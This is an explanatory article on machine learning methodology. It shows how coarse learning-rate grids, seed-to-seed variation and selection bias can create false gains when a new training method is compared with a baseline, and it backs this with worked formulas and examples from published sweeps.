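# Coarse learning-rate grids and random seeds as sources of false gains in deep learning comparisons

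## Background: how a new training method is compared with a baseline

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each of which should lower the network's error on example data. Researchers regularly propose improvements to this process, such as a new optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), a new way of connecting the network's layers, or a new measure of error. To support a proposal, they usually train one network with the new method and another with an established method, the baseline, then score both on the same benchmark and report the difference as the gain.

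A new method's measured gain over a baseline can be false. Researchers must choose each method's settings before training and can try only a few, so the ones they try may happen to suit the new method better. Training also involves chance, so two runs with the same settings end with different scores. False gains of this kind can arise without any dishonesty, and a finer search or more runs would erase them. Readers cannot detect them from a results table with one number per method.

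### The comparison, step by step

A hyperparameter is a setting that someone fixes before training. Yoshua Bengio described it as "basically an outside control knob" in *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012). Examples are the learning rate, the weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) and the batch size (the number of examples per step). The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. In the simplest training rule, a weight moves by the learning rate times the gradient, which is the slope of the error with respect to that weight. With a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01, the weight moves by 0.02.

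The best learning rate generally differs from method to method, so a fair comparison has to tune it separately for each one. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a guide for practitioners, classes the learning rate as a "nuisance" hyperparameter because its value is not of interest in itself, but the comparison means little unless it is tuned.

1. Choose a list of learning rates to try, the grid.
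2. Train the new method at every rate in the grid, and the baseline likewise.
3. Score each run on validation data, which are examples kept out of training, and keep the best rate for each method.
4. Score each method at its chosen rate on test data, which played no part in the training or the choice.
5. Subtract the baseline's test score from the new method's.

Someone with 10,000 labelled images might train on 8,000, choose the learning rate on 1,000 and test on the last 1,000. The test needs separate images because the run that scores best on the images used to choose the learning rate does so partly by luck, which makes that score too high.

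*Bilateral Log-Linear Attention* (2026) compares four network architectures carefully. The researchers trained each architecture at four learning rates with five random seeds (a seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices), for 80 runs in total. For each architecture, they picked the learning rate with the highest mean validation accuracy. They then retrained each architecture at its chosen rate with ten new seeds and evaluated each of these 40 final runs once on the test data.

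Choosing learning rates on test data can flatter a new method. *Planning to Learn* (2026), which compares measures of error to train on, has no separate validation data and states that it makes every selection on test scores, including a choice among learning rates of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01. *EvE* (2026), which presents an optimizer, checked the effect of this practice on its own saved runs. It had picked the best of five learning rates for each method on test data, and it redid the choice with validation data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, no baseline's result changed by more than 0.12 percentage points, and EvE's stayed at 97.03%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, EvE's chosen rate dropped from 0.01 to 0.0001, and its test loss (an error measure, lower is better) worsened from 0.640 to 0.654. EvE was behind the baselines on GSM8K with either rate, so the ranking held.

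### Grids and best-of-grid results

Learning-rate grids are nearly always log-spaced, so neighbouring rates differ by a constant ratio. Bengio's reason was that 0.01 and 0.011 are likely to give very similar results, whereas 0.001 and 0.002 could give quite different ones, although both pairs differ by 0.001. The ratio between neighbours is the grid factor, a term that also appears in *Learning Rate Annealing Improves Tuning Robustness in Stochastic Optimization* (2025). The grid 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 has a factor of 10, and the grid 0.001, 0.002, 0.004 has a factor of 2. The factor varies considerably between papers. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) uses a fine grid with a factor of √2, about 1.41, while the four rates in *Bilateral Log-Linear Attention* are spaced by a factor of about 3.2.

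The score at the grid point that did best is the best-of-grid result, and it is what papers usually report. *Depth Memory* (2026) prints the whole grid, which makes it possible to see what the reported number leaves out. These are the final losses of three designs of language model at the 1.5B scale, on text that the models had not seen in training:

| Learning rate | PreLN (standard design) | AttnRes (Block) | mHC |
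|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 2.2554 | 2.2333 | 2.2336 |
| 0.001 | 2.2496 | 2.2257 | 2.2244 |
| 0.002 | 2.2633 | 2.2437 | 2.2366 |

All three designs do best at a learning rate of 0.001. At that rate, mHC beats the standard design by 0.0252 and AttnRes by 0.0013. Moving one grid step away from 0.001 worsens each design's result by 0.006 to 0.018. mHC's lead over the standard design is larger than that, and mHC is ahead of it at every rate. Its lead over AttnRes is much smaller, and AttnRes is ahead at 0.0005. Each design may also lose some performance because its true best rate lies between or beyond the grid points. This grid error could easily be larger than 0.0013 for either mHC or AttnRes, so we can't tell from the table which of the two is better.

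At least the best points here lie in the middle of the grid. When the best point is at an end of the grid (an edge optimum), better values probably lie outside it, and both Bengio and Google advise extending the search. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* extended its search until every best point was interior. Bengio also thought three values too few even when the middle one is best, because noise in the results can put the minimum in the wrong place.

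### Why the learning rate gets the attention

Bengio wrote that if there is time to tune only one hyperparameter, it should be the learning rate, to within about a factor of 2. Google's *Learning rate* gives a similar rule of thumb for the popular optimizer Adam, which is to tune only the learning rate when fewer than ten runs are available.

A small calculation shows why the learning rate matters so much. Suppose the loss is a parabola with curvature 10. Each step of plain gradient descent then multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − 10η, where η is the learning rate. At η = 0.001 the multiplier is 0.99, and 37% of the distance is left after 100 steps. At η = 0.1 it is 0, and training reaches the minimum in one step. At η = 0.25 it is −1.5, so every step overshoots and ends farther from the minimum than it began. Training diverges when η exceeds 2 divided by the curvature, which is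 0.2 here. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) explains that with many weights the largest curvature sets the limit. One steep direction can therefore force slow progress in all the flat ones. Large networks often train past this limit without diverging, so the formula explains why there is a ceiling but does not reliably locate it.

Real sweeps have the same shape. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, planned 1,008 runs that adapted existing language models to customers' tasks. In 38 of them the model failed to improve on its starting point, and all 38 used the highest learning rate in the grid for LoRA, a technique that trains a small add-on in place of all the weights. In a follow-up on one model, they compared a constant rate with one that decays during training. At 0.0001 the constant rate did better by 0.0175 nats (the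 unit of loss), which suggests that the steps were too small. At 0.003 the constant-rate runs ended with a loss 1.7 to 5.0 nats above their own lowest. However, using 0.001 for every LoRA run raised the loss by less than 0.01 nats relative to tuning each case. Some methods have a wide range of good rates, and a rough search is enough for them.

Using the same learning rate for both methods can make a comparison very misleading, though. In *Minibatch persistency, eight years later*, Fischetti (2026) studied a technique that takes several training steps on the same batch of data. Four small steps on one batch are roughly equivalent to a single step at four times the learning rate, so an untuned comparison might measure only the effect of changing the learning rate. He therefore tuned the learning rate separately for each method, trying the same number of rates for both.

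### Why grids are short

Each grid point requires a full training run, or a large part of one. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) estimates that nine runs with an 8-billion-parameter language model take about 10²² arithmetic operations. For *Predictable Scale* (2025), a team from StepFun, Fudan University and Megvii used nearly one million GPU hours on 3,700 language models to map the best learning rates and batch sizes, an amount of compute that few groups have.

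Learning-rate grids shrink as models grow. *LayerRoPE* (2026) tried eight rates per method at 60 million parameters, then four, three and two at successively larger sizes. At 1 billion it tried none, because a sweep would have taken too much compute, and extrapolated each method's rate from the smaller models. Fischetti had a free allowance of 30 GPU hours a week, and his first design needed about 1,725 in all. He shrank the model and the data and cut the grid from six rates to four, spaced about a factor of 3 apart. The baseline's best rate was then the same grid point at all three batch sizes he tested, which spanned a sixteenfold range. He concludes that the grid locates the optimum only to within a factor of about 3.

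### What the random seed does

The seed determines, among other things, the initial weights and the order in which the network sees the data, so running the same recipe with two different seeds produces two different networks. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a language model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on their benchmark.

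Three statistics describe such a spread. The standard deviation is the typical distance of a single run from the mean, here 4.4 points around a mean of 73.8. The standard error is the uncertainty of the mean, calculated as the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 4.4/√3, or 2.5 points. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, here 6%, and allows comparison between benchmarks with different scales. All three are rough with only three runs, and the two researchers suspected that runs occasionally collapsed more than that they varied evenly. Still, they had spent weeks interpreting the effects of data and recipe, and the gap of 7.7 points between the best and worst seeds was larger than any of those effects they had measured.

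An error bar is only useful if it covers the relevant source of randomness. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) computes a standard error over the 204,800 text samples in its validation set, which accounts for the choice of samples but not for variation between training runs. It then reports a standard deviation of 0.0027 in the loss across five seeds of a small model, and concludes that the seed is the dominant source of uncertainty. This standard deviation is about twice the 0.0013 difference between mHC and AttnRes in the table above, though the models there are far larger and may well vary less between seeds.

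The size of the seed effect is hard to predict. In *PatchAdaNet* (2026), an image-classification study, the coefficient of variation was at most 1.2% on two datasets, but for one network on a third dataset it was 18.4%, with scores from 17.9 to 28.5. Certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a small disturbance provably cannot change the network's answer, can vary even more. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% over ten seeds.

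### Picard's scan of 10,000 seeds

Bengio wrote in 2012 that the choice of seed usually had only a slight effect and that researchers could mostly ignore it while searching hyperparameters. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, tested how large the effect was in computer vision. He trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 seeds for 30 seconds each, then with 500 seeds for twice as long. Training from scratch on the larger ImageNet dataset would have taken too much compute, so he fine-tuned three pretrained networks with 50 seeds each.

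| Experiment | Seeds | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, short | 10,000 | 90.02 | 0.23 | 89.01 | 90.83 |
| CIFAR-10, long | 500 | 90.70 | 0.20 | 90.14 | 91.41 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 50 | 75.48 | 0.10 | 75.25 | 75.69 |
| ImageNet, self-supervised ResNet50 | 50 | 75.15 | 0.08 | 74.98 | 75.35 |
| ImageNet, self-supervised vision transformer | 50 | 76.83 | 0.11 | 76.63 | 77.09 |

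The best of the 10,000 seeds scored 1.82 points higher than the worst. Picard notes that vision researchers widely treat a difference of that size as significant, enough to argue for publication at a selective venue. For ImageNet, he puts the threshold at about half a point, which is roughly the gap between the best and worst of 50 seeds.

The 1.82 figure is a poor guide to an ordinary comparison, which uses far fewer than 10,000 seeds, because the gap between extremes grows with the number of runs. The standard deviation is more useful. If the scores follow a bell curve, two single runs of the short recipe differ by more than half a point about one time in eight. That is often enough to matter when papers report only one run per experiment, which Picard complained was common. He also worried that researchers who keep tweaking and rerunning a model are sampling seeds without meaning to, and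 that reviewers then favour the submissions with the best numbers. This is selection bias, in which reporting the best of several noisy results makes a method look better than it is.

Picard acknowledged that his CIFAR-10 networks reached only about 2016-level accuracy, and that more accurate networks might vary less. He also noted that the ImageNet runs probably understate the variation, since all 50 runs of a network shared the same pretrained weights except in the last layer.

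Later evidence contradicted his inference that the steady spread after convergence meant some seeds were intrinsically better than others. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) trained CIFAR-10 networks 60,000 times per setting and split the test images into two halves. With long training, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 points and a range of 1.4. But the quarter of the runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points, so their seeds had mostly produced networks that happened to suit those particular test images. With very short training, the advantage did carry over to the other half. In either case, the score on the standard test set varies between runs, which still affects comparisons of two methods.

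### Two separate questions

Readers of a reported gain need to know whether the search found good settings for each method and whether the result would repeat with another seed. Google's guide calls the uncertainty from the procedure for choosing hyperparameters "study variance" and the uncertainty from the seed "trial variance". The guide reports cases where study variance was the larger of the two and cases where it was much smaller, so one can't be used to estimate the other. Measuring study variance directly requires repeating the whole search, which few papers do.

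Repeating runs with different seeds takes less compute, at least for small models. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) reports results for a 125-million-parameter model trained with four optimizers and three seeds each. The standard deviations were at most 0.006, and the four optimizers finished in the same order on every seed. The new optimizer beat the common baseline AdamW by 0.032 but lost to another established optimizer, NorMuon, by 0.018. At 772 million parameters, a single run could take 120,000 steps, and repeating every configuration was not feasible.

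Those three seeds are good evidence that the ranking would repeat at the settings the team used, but they can't show whether AdamW would have closed the gap at a learning rate nobody tried. Similarly, the ten fresh seeds in *Bilateral Log-Linear Attention* give a good estimate of how each architecture performs at its chosen learning rate, but not at a rate halfway between two grid points.

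## How a coarse grid can create a gain: a worked model

We can use a simple model of the search to estimate how much performance a method can lose when its best learning rate lies between two grid points. The model requires a formula for how the loss rises as the learning rate moves away from its best value, and an assumption about where that value falls relative to the grid. We can then calculate how large a gap the grid can create by chance between two equally good methods, and compare it with the variation between random seeds.

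### The loss as a parabola

Let x be the base-2 logarithm of the learning rate, so that adding 1 to x doubles the rate. Near the best value, x*, the model treats the final loss as a parabola:

L(x) = L* + (c/2)(x − x*)²

L* is the lowest loss the method can reach. The curvature, c, sets how quickly the loss rises as the learning rate moves away from its best value. A rate that is too high or too low by a factor of 2 raises the loss by c/2, and a factor of 4 raises it by four times as much.

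Any smooth curve is close to a parabola near its lowest point, but a learning-rate grid may extend well beyond that region. Two sets of fine sweeps suggest that the approximation often holds over a useful range. Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling*, trained a single-layer network at 16 learning rates per batch size and found a broad basin that is quadratic in the logarithm of the rate. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) fits the same shape to language-model losses at eight learning rates and relies on fits that explain more than 99% of the variation in loss.

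Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) show in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* that if the loss curves upwards around its minimum, the extra loss from searching on a grid grows with the square of the grid's spacing. They assume that the distance from the optimum to the nearest grid point is proportional to the spacing. This holds on average if the optimum falls at random relative to the grid, but it can fail if someone chose the grid knowing where the optimum was.

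### Deriving the grid error

Let h be the distance between neighbouring grid points on the log₂ scale. A grid factor of 2 gives h = 1, a factor of 4 gives h = 2, and a factor of 10 gives h = 3.32. If u is the distance from the optimum to the nearest grid point, the grid error is (c/2)u².

For now, assume that the optimum lies inside the grid, so u is at most h/2. Putting u = h/2 into the formula gives the largest possible grid error:

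largest grid error = ch²/8

If the optimum is equally likely to be anywhere between two points, u is spread evenly between 0 and h/2. The average of u² is then h²/12, which gives:

mean grid error = ch²/24

The standard deviation takes one more step. The average of u⁴ is h⁴/80, so the variance of u² is h⁴/80 − (h²/12)² = h⁴/180. Taking the square root and multiplying by c/2 gives:

standard deviation of the grid error = ch²/√720, or about ch²/27

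Suppose two methods have the same L* and the same curvature, but their optima fall independently of each other. Both lose ch²/24 on average, so the expected difference between their best-of-grid results is zero. But the variances add, so the difference has a standard deviation of √2 × ch²/√720, or about ch²/19. This error is present even if training involves no randomness.

### An illustrative example

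The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that missing the best learning rate by a factor of 2 raises the loss by 0.01 nats, so c = 0.02 per squared doubling.

| Grid factor | Mean grid error | Largest grid error | Standard deviation of the difference between two methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0008 | 0.0025 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.028 | 0.012 |

The error grows with the square of h. With tenfold grid spacing, a new method equal to the baseline comes out at least 0.01 nats ahead about 20% of the time and at least 0.01 nats behind equally often. With fourfold spacing, the grid alone can't produce a gap larger than 0.01 nats.

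At least one real comparison has curvatures c near 0.02. When three grid points are one doubling apart, c is the sum of the two outer losses minus twice the middle one. The losses from *Depth Memory* in the previous section give 0.020 for the standard design, 0.026 for AttnRes and 0.021 for mHC.

The same three points also give an estimate of the loss at the bottom of the parabola, between the grid points. This minimum is below the middle loss by the squared difference of the outer losses divided by 8c, which is 0.0005 for AttnRes and 0.00005 for mHC. Using the estimated minimums shrinks mHC's lead from 0.0013 to 0.0008, so the grid probably accounts for less than half of the lead, although the grid's largest possible error here is about 0.003. The remaining lead is well within the range of seed noise.

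Reading the minimum off a fitted curve in this way reduces grid error with little extra compute. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* fits a quadratic surface over learning rate and batch size, using at least 15 points per fit, because its twofold grid was coarse and its losses were noisy. The paper says that the fit adds some uncertainty of its own.

Other models are much more sensitive to the learning rate. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization*, halving the best learning rate raised the loss by 0.029 nats for a model with 208 million parameters. It raised the loss by 0.069 nats for a model with 2.3 billion parameters under the same set-up, without a correction for depth. These increases correspond to curvatures of about 0.06 and 0.14, three and seven times the illustrative value.

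### The break-even grid factor

Suppose the seed standard deviation, σ, is 0.005 nats and each method gets one run at its chosen rate. Seed noise alone then gives the difference between the two runs a standard deviation of √2 × 0.005, or about 0.007 nats. This is larger than the grid's contribution at factors of 2 and 4, but smaller than at a factor of 10.

The two are equal when ch²/√360 = √2σ, which rearranges to:

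h² = √720 × σ/c, or about 27σ/c

With σ = 0.005 and c = 0.02, h² is 6.7, so h is 2.6 doublings, a grid factor of about 6. The grid matters more than the seed when it is coarser than this, and less when it is finer.

The break-even factor depends on both inputs, and 0.005 may be too high for large language models. The OpenEuroLLM team's figure was 0.0027. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three separately drawn pools of a billion tokens each. The standard deviation of the loss across the pools ranged from 0.0002 to 0.0032, depending on the batch size and the length of training. This gives the following break-even factors:

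| Cost of a twofold miss (nats) | σ = 0.001 | σ = 0.0027 | σ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.03 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.07 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The example is therefore the case in the table where a coarse grid matters least. For most of the other combinations, a grid with a factor of 3 already adds more error than a single seed does.

### Why more seeds do not help

Rerunning each method at its chosen learning rate with n seeds shrinks the seed part of the standard deviation by a factor of √n. The grid part does not change, because every rerun has the same grid error.

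This table gives the total standard deviation of the difference in the illustrative example, with both sources combined:

| Seeds per method | Twofold grid | Tenfold grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0071 | 0.0136 |
| 3 | 0.0042 | 0.0123 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 0.0118 |
| Unlimited | 0.0011 | 0.0116 |

Running ten seeds is worthwhile with the twofold grid but nearly useless with the tenfold grid, where it can also mislead. With the tenfold grid, the uncertainty of the difference calculated from the ten seeds would be 0.0022, less than a fifth of the true figure.

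Fischetti is open about this problem in his own experiments. He ran his four-rate grid, with its factor of about 3, using one seed and a quarter of the training budget. He then ran the best two rates for each method and batch size at full length with eight seeds each, 144 runs in total, and stated that this final stage did not refine the grid. If his task had the curvature and seed noise of the illustrative example, eight seeds would have reduced the seed part of the difference to 0.0025, and the grid part would have stayed at 0.0026. (He measured the number of steps needed to reach a target loss, so the figures only indicate the proportions.)

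*Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) follows a similar plan at a larger scale. The researchers mostly chose learning rates with seed 42 alone, then reported means over three seeds for models of up to 3.1 billion parameters. They note that comparisons of this size rarely include replication with independent seeds, so this is better than usual practice. But it has the same gap, and seed 42 also appears to be one of the three seeds in the means. In that case, if a learning rate won the search partly by luck, a third of that luck remains in the reported mean.

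### Selection bias

That leftover luck is an example of selection bias. Imagine m runs that are all equally good, so that their scores differ only by seed noise with standard deviation σ. If the noise follows a bell curve, the expected advantage of the best run over the average run is:

| Runs (m) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected advantage of the best run | 0.56σ | 0.85σ | 1.16σ | 1.54σ | 2.04σ |

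With σ = 0.005, the best of three runs is on average 0.004 nats better than the mean, and the best of ten is 0.008 nats better. If both methods get the same number of runs, these advantages cancel on average. If the new method gets ten runs and the baseline gets three, the new method appears better by 0.69σ, or 0.0035 nats, even when the two are equally good.

The new method also wins 77% of the time. None of the 13 runs has a real advantage, so each is equally likely to score best, and ten of them belong to the new method.

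The relevant budget includes every run that could have ended up in the paper. If a team tries 30 variants of an idea, none of which has any effect, and reports the best one, it can expect an apparent gain of about 0.010 nats over the average variant. The unintentional seed sampling that worried Picard can produce a gain large enough to publish in this way.

These figures are upper limits for a learning-rate grid, because its points are not all equally good. In the illustrative example with a twofold grid, a point one doubling away from the optimum is worse by 0.01, or 2σ, and will rarely score best by chance. But noise can lead researchers to choose the wrong grid point. If the optimum lies a quarter of the way from one point to the next, the nearer point is truly better by 0.005, but with one run each the farther one will score better about 24% of the time.

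Rerunning the chosen learning rate with fresh seeds removes the selection bias from the reported score, so the final runs in *Bilateral Log-Linear Attention* were a sound design. But rerunning doesn't correct a wrong choice of rate, which extra seeds can prevent only if researchers use them during the search.

Unequal budgets also cause unequal grid errors. Suppose both methods search the same hundredfold range of learning rates, the baseline with three points and the new method with ten. The baseline's mean grid error is 0.0092 and the new method's is 0.0005. The new method therefore gains 0.0087 from the finer grid, in addition to any gain from selection.

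Lee and colleagues faced a version of this problem. They wanted the lowest loss across several batch sizes at each amount of training data, but the number of batch sizes with a result fell from four to one as the amount of data grew. The minimum over fewer runs tends to be higher, so the bias would have changed along the curve and distorted its slope. They avoided this by fitting all the batch sizes together instead of taking the minimum.

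### Edge optima, centred grids and copied rates

So far the grid error has been random and as likely to favour the baseline as the new method, but some common choices make it consistently favour one of them.

An edge optimum can be the most damaging case because the limit of ch²/8 no longer applies. If the optimum lies a distance d beyond the end of the grid, the grid error is (c/2)d², however finely spaced the points are. Suppose researchers try three learning rates, spaced by a factor of 2 and centred on the new method's best rate, and the baseline's best rate is eight times that rate. The baseline's optimum is then two doublings above the top of the grid, and the baseline loses 0.04 nats in the illustrative example. With a spacing factor of 10, the top of the grid would have been close to the baseline's optimum, and the baseline would have lost only 0.001 nats.

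With a fixed number of runs, a finer grid is also narrower, so it's not always the safer choice. Bengio and Google advise extending the grid to fix this. Lee and colleagues extended the grid for one optimizer down to a rate of 0.00001 so that every optimum fell inside it, not on the boundary. The OpenEuroLLM team chose their combinations of learning rate and batch size so that the best one was never on the boundary. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) describes both this adjustment and the other common one, a second, finer grid around the best point. Both methods in a comparison need the same treatment, because giving only the new method a second grid is another source of false gains.

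A grid can also favour one method even when no optimum lies at its edge. Researchers may have developed the new method at one learning rate and then built the grid around it. If that rate is the method's optimum, its grid error is zero, while the baseline loses ch²/24 on average. In the illustrative example, this is a gain of 0.003 with a fourfold grid and 0.009 with a tenfold one. Unlike the random errors above, this gain always favours the new method, so it would not average out over many papers that built their grids this way.

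Copying a learning rate from one method to another has a similar effect. If the two optima are d doublings apart, the method using the other's rate loses (c/2)d². Copying the baseline's rate to the new method therefore makes the new method look worse than it is, and copying the new method's rate to the baseline exaggerates the gain.

The hypersphere study gives an idea of how large the false gain can be. It compares Muon, an optimizer for language models, with MuonH, a variant that holds the size of each weight matrix constant. The fitted best learning rates were 0.0222 for Muon and 0.0155 for MuonH, about half a doubling apart, and MuonH's best loss was lower by 0.004. If Muon's loss rises as steeply away from its best learning rate as MuonH's does, running Muon at MuonH's rate would raise its loss by about 0.008. MuonH would then appear to lead by 0.012, three times its actual lead.

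### When the errors cancel

If two methods have the same optimum and the same curvature, they have the same grid error on a shared grid, so the error cancels in the comparison even when the grid is coarse. If the optima are a small distance d apart, the errors still mostly cancel, and their difference has a standard deviation of about cdh/√12, which grows with h rather than h².

Small changes to a network's architecture often satisfy this condition. In the hypersphere study, three versions of the attention mechanism had fitted optimal learning rates between 0.0149 and 0.0158, less than a tenth of a doubling apart. With a tenfold grid and the illustrative curvature, the standard deviation of the difference would be 0.0016 for such a pair, compared with 0.012 for two methods with unrelated optima.

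A coarse sweep is weaker evidence for a new optimizer than for a new kind of layer, even if the two papers use the same grid, because changing the optimizer tends to shift the best learning rate more. Even Muon and MuonH, which are closely related, have best rates that differ by a factor of 1.4. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, the useful rates for Adam and plain gradient descent differed by a factor of about 100.

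### When a coarse grid hides a real gain

The same error can make a better method look worse. In the illustrative example, a new method with a real advantage of 0.01 nats scores worse than the baseline about 20% of the time with tenfold grids, even with unlimited seeds.

This seems to have happened to MuonH. In one comparison, *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* tuned each method on a coarse grid of six learning rates (0.002, 0.004, 0.008, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04). MuonH's best loss was 2.4845, at 0.01, and Muon's was 2.4777, at 0.02, so Muon was better by 0.007 on this grid. But the paper also reports a finer sweep of MuonH for a model of the same size, trained on the same amount of data. In that sweep MuonH reached 2.4693 at a rate of 0.016, which is better than Muon's result by 0.008.

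The coarse list has a point close to Muon's fitted optimum of 0.0222, so Muon lost very little because of the grid. MuonH's optimum falls in the gap between 0.01 and 0.02, and MuonH lost about 0.015. If the seed standard deviation is near the 0.0027 that the OpenEuroLLM team measured, a difference of 0.015 between two runs is about four standard deviations, which is hard to attribute to chance.

The same gap affected a comparison of two additions to a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many parts. With finely tuned rates at small scale, the model with both additions beat the models with only one by about 0.006. The best rate on the coarse list for the model with both was 0.01, but its fitted optimum was about 0.014, almost exactly halfway between 0.01 and 0.02 on a log scale. At larger scale, the models with one addition, trained at 0.014,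 beat the model with both, trained at 0.01. The parabola predicts this reversal, because with the penalty measured above for the smallest model, a 1.4-fold miss comes to about 0.007, slightly more than the real gain.

### Where the model breaks down

The parabola's largest weakness is its symmetry, because real loss curves often rise more steeply at high learning rates. For MuonH at 208 million parameters, raising the rate from 0.016 to 0.020 increased the loss by 0.023 nats, while lowering it to 0.012, a slightly larger proportional change, increased the loss by only 0.005. The researchers left the results at 0.020 out of some of their fits because training behaved differently there. High rates can also cause a run to fail entirely, as happened to one of the three seeds in one configuration of the orthogonality study.

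Grid error is larger when the loss rises steeply above the optimal learning rate. In the extreme case, every rate above the optimum is useless, and the best usable grid point is always the next one below. The optimum can then be a full step away from it instead of half a step. The formulas for grid error still hold with 2h in place of h, so every grid error is four times as large. The break-even factor in the illustrative example drops from 6 to about 2.5. MuonH loses 0.015 on the coarse list, about twice the largest error that a symmetric parabola allows for a gap of one doubling, because its curve rises steeply above 0.016.

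Some curves are flatter than the example assumes. Lee and colleagues found that the loss in their small network changed little over a severalfold range of learning rates. *Learning Rate Annealing Improves Tuning Robustness in Stochastic Optimization* found that schedules that lower the learning rate during training also reduce the harm from a coarse grid. Because c has no universal value, anyone applying the formulas to a particular paper needs to estimate it from that paper's own sweep.

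The two methods may also have different curvatures, in which case their average grid errors no longer cancel. If the baseline has c = 0.06 and the new method has c = 0.02, a tenfold grid gives the new method an average advantage of 0.018 nats, even if both reach the same loss when finely tuned. A method that tolerates a badly chosen learning rate is useful to people who can run only a coarse search. But the gain is spurious if a paper reports it as a lower achievable loss, because a fine enough grid would remove it.

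The model covers only one hyperparameter. Muon, unlike MuonH, also needs a weight decay, and in the hypersphere study setting it four times too high raised the loss by 0.021 nats. Each extra hyperparameter adds its own grid error, and halving the spacing for every hyperparameter doubles the number of runs with one hyperparameter, quadruples it with two and multiplies it by eight with three.

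## What has been proved about coarse and selective searches

The model in the previous section assumed that the loss is a parabola in the logarithm of the learning rate. Two groups have proved related results without that assumption. Attia and Koren worked out how much a run can lose when its learning rate is too high (*Learning Rate Annealing Improves Tuning Robustness in Stochastic Optimization*). Cooper, Lu and colleagues examined how the choice of settings to search can determine which of two methods appears better (*Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, 2021).

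### The cost of a learning rate that is too high

Attia and Koren analyse stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each step follows a noisy estimate of the gradient. They assume that the loss is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with no separate valleys), that the weights stay within a region of diameter D, and that the gradients have a typical size of at most G.

After T steps at a fixed learning rate η, the average of the weights over the run has a loss that exceeds the minimum by at most:

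D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2

The first term accounts for moving too slowly and shrinks as the learning rate rises. The second accounts for overshooting and grows with the rate. Their sum is smallest at the tuned rate η = D/(G√T), where it equals DG/√T.

The misspecification factor, ρ, is the rate actually used divided by the tuned rate, so ρ = 10 means a rate ten times too high. Putting ρ into the formula multiplies the guarantee by:

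1/(2ρ) + ρ/2

A learning rate twice too high worsens the guarantee by a factor of 1.25, and one ten times too high by a factor of 5.05. For large ρ, this factor grows in proportion to ρ. Near ρ = 1, it is approximately quadratic in log ρ, which gives the earlier model some theoretical support.

Because a guarantee can be pessimistic, Attia and Koren also constructed a problem in which the damage occurs. The loss is G|x|, a V with equally steep sides, and every step has length ηG. A run that starts three quarters of a step to the right of the minimum lands a quarter of a step to the left of it, then jumps back, and keeps alternating between these two points. Its average position is a quarter of a step from the minimum, so doubling the learning rate doubles the final error. Weighting some steps more heavily in the average doesn't help, because for any fixed weights there is a starting point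 with an error at least this large.

### Why decaying schedules lose less

Many training runs gradually lower the learning rate. Attia and Koren study schedules that multiply the starting rate by (1 − u)^p, where u is the fraction of training completed and p is the degree of the decay. The rate falls to zero in a straight line when p = 1, while p = 2 makes it fall faster at first and flatten out near zero. The popular cosine schedule, which follows half a cosine wave from 1 down to 0, behaves like p = 2 because it has a similar shape near the end.

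They prove that if the starting rate is ρ times too high, the guarantee for the final weights worsens by a factor of about ρ^(1/(2p+1)), apart from a term that becomes negligible in long runs. For cosine decay the factor is of order ρ^(1/5).

| Misspecification factor ρ | Fixed rate | Linear decay (p = 1) | Quadratic decay (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 5.05 | 2.15 | 1.58 |
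| 50 | 25.0 | 3.68 | 2.19 |

A rate that starts too high and falls to zero must pass through good values on the way. The proof therefore ignores the steps before some moment and treats the weights at that moment as a new starting point. This works because every point in the region is within D of the minimum, however badly the early steps went. With ρ = 10 and linear decay, the proof restarts when about 22% of the steps remain and the rate has fallen to 2.15 times the tuned starting value. The high starting rate still does some harm because fewer steps remain after the restart. The schedule needs to reach zero, because a rate that falls as one over the square root of the step number still does worse in proportion to ρ.

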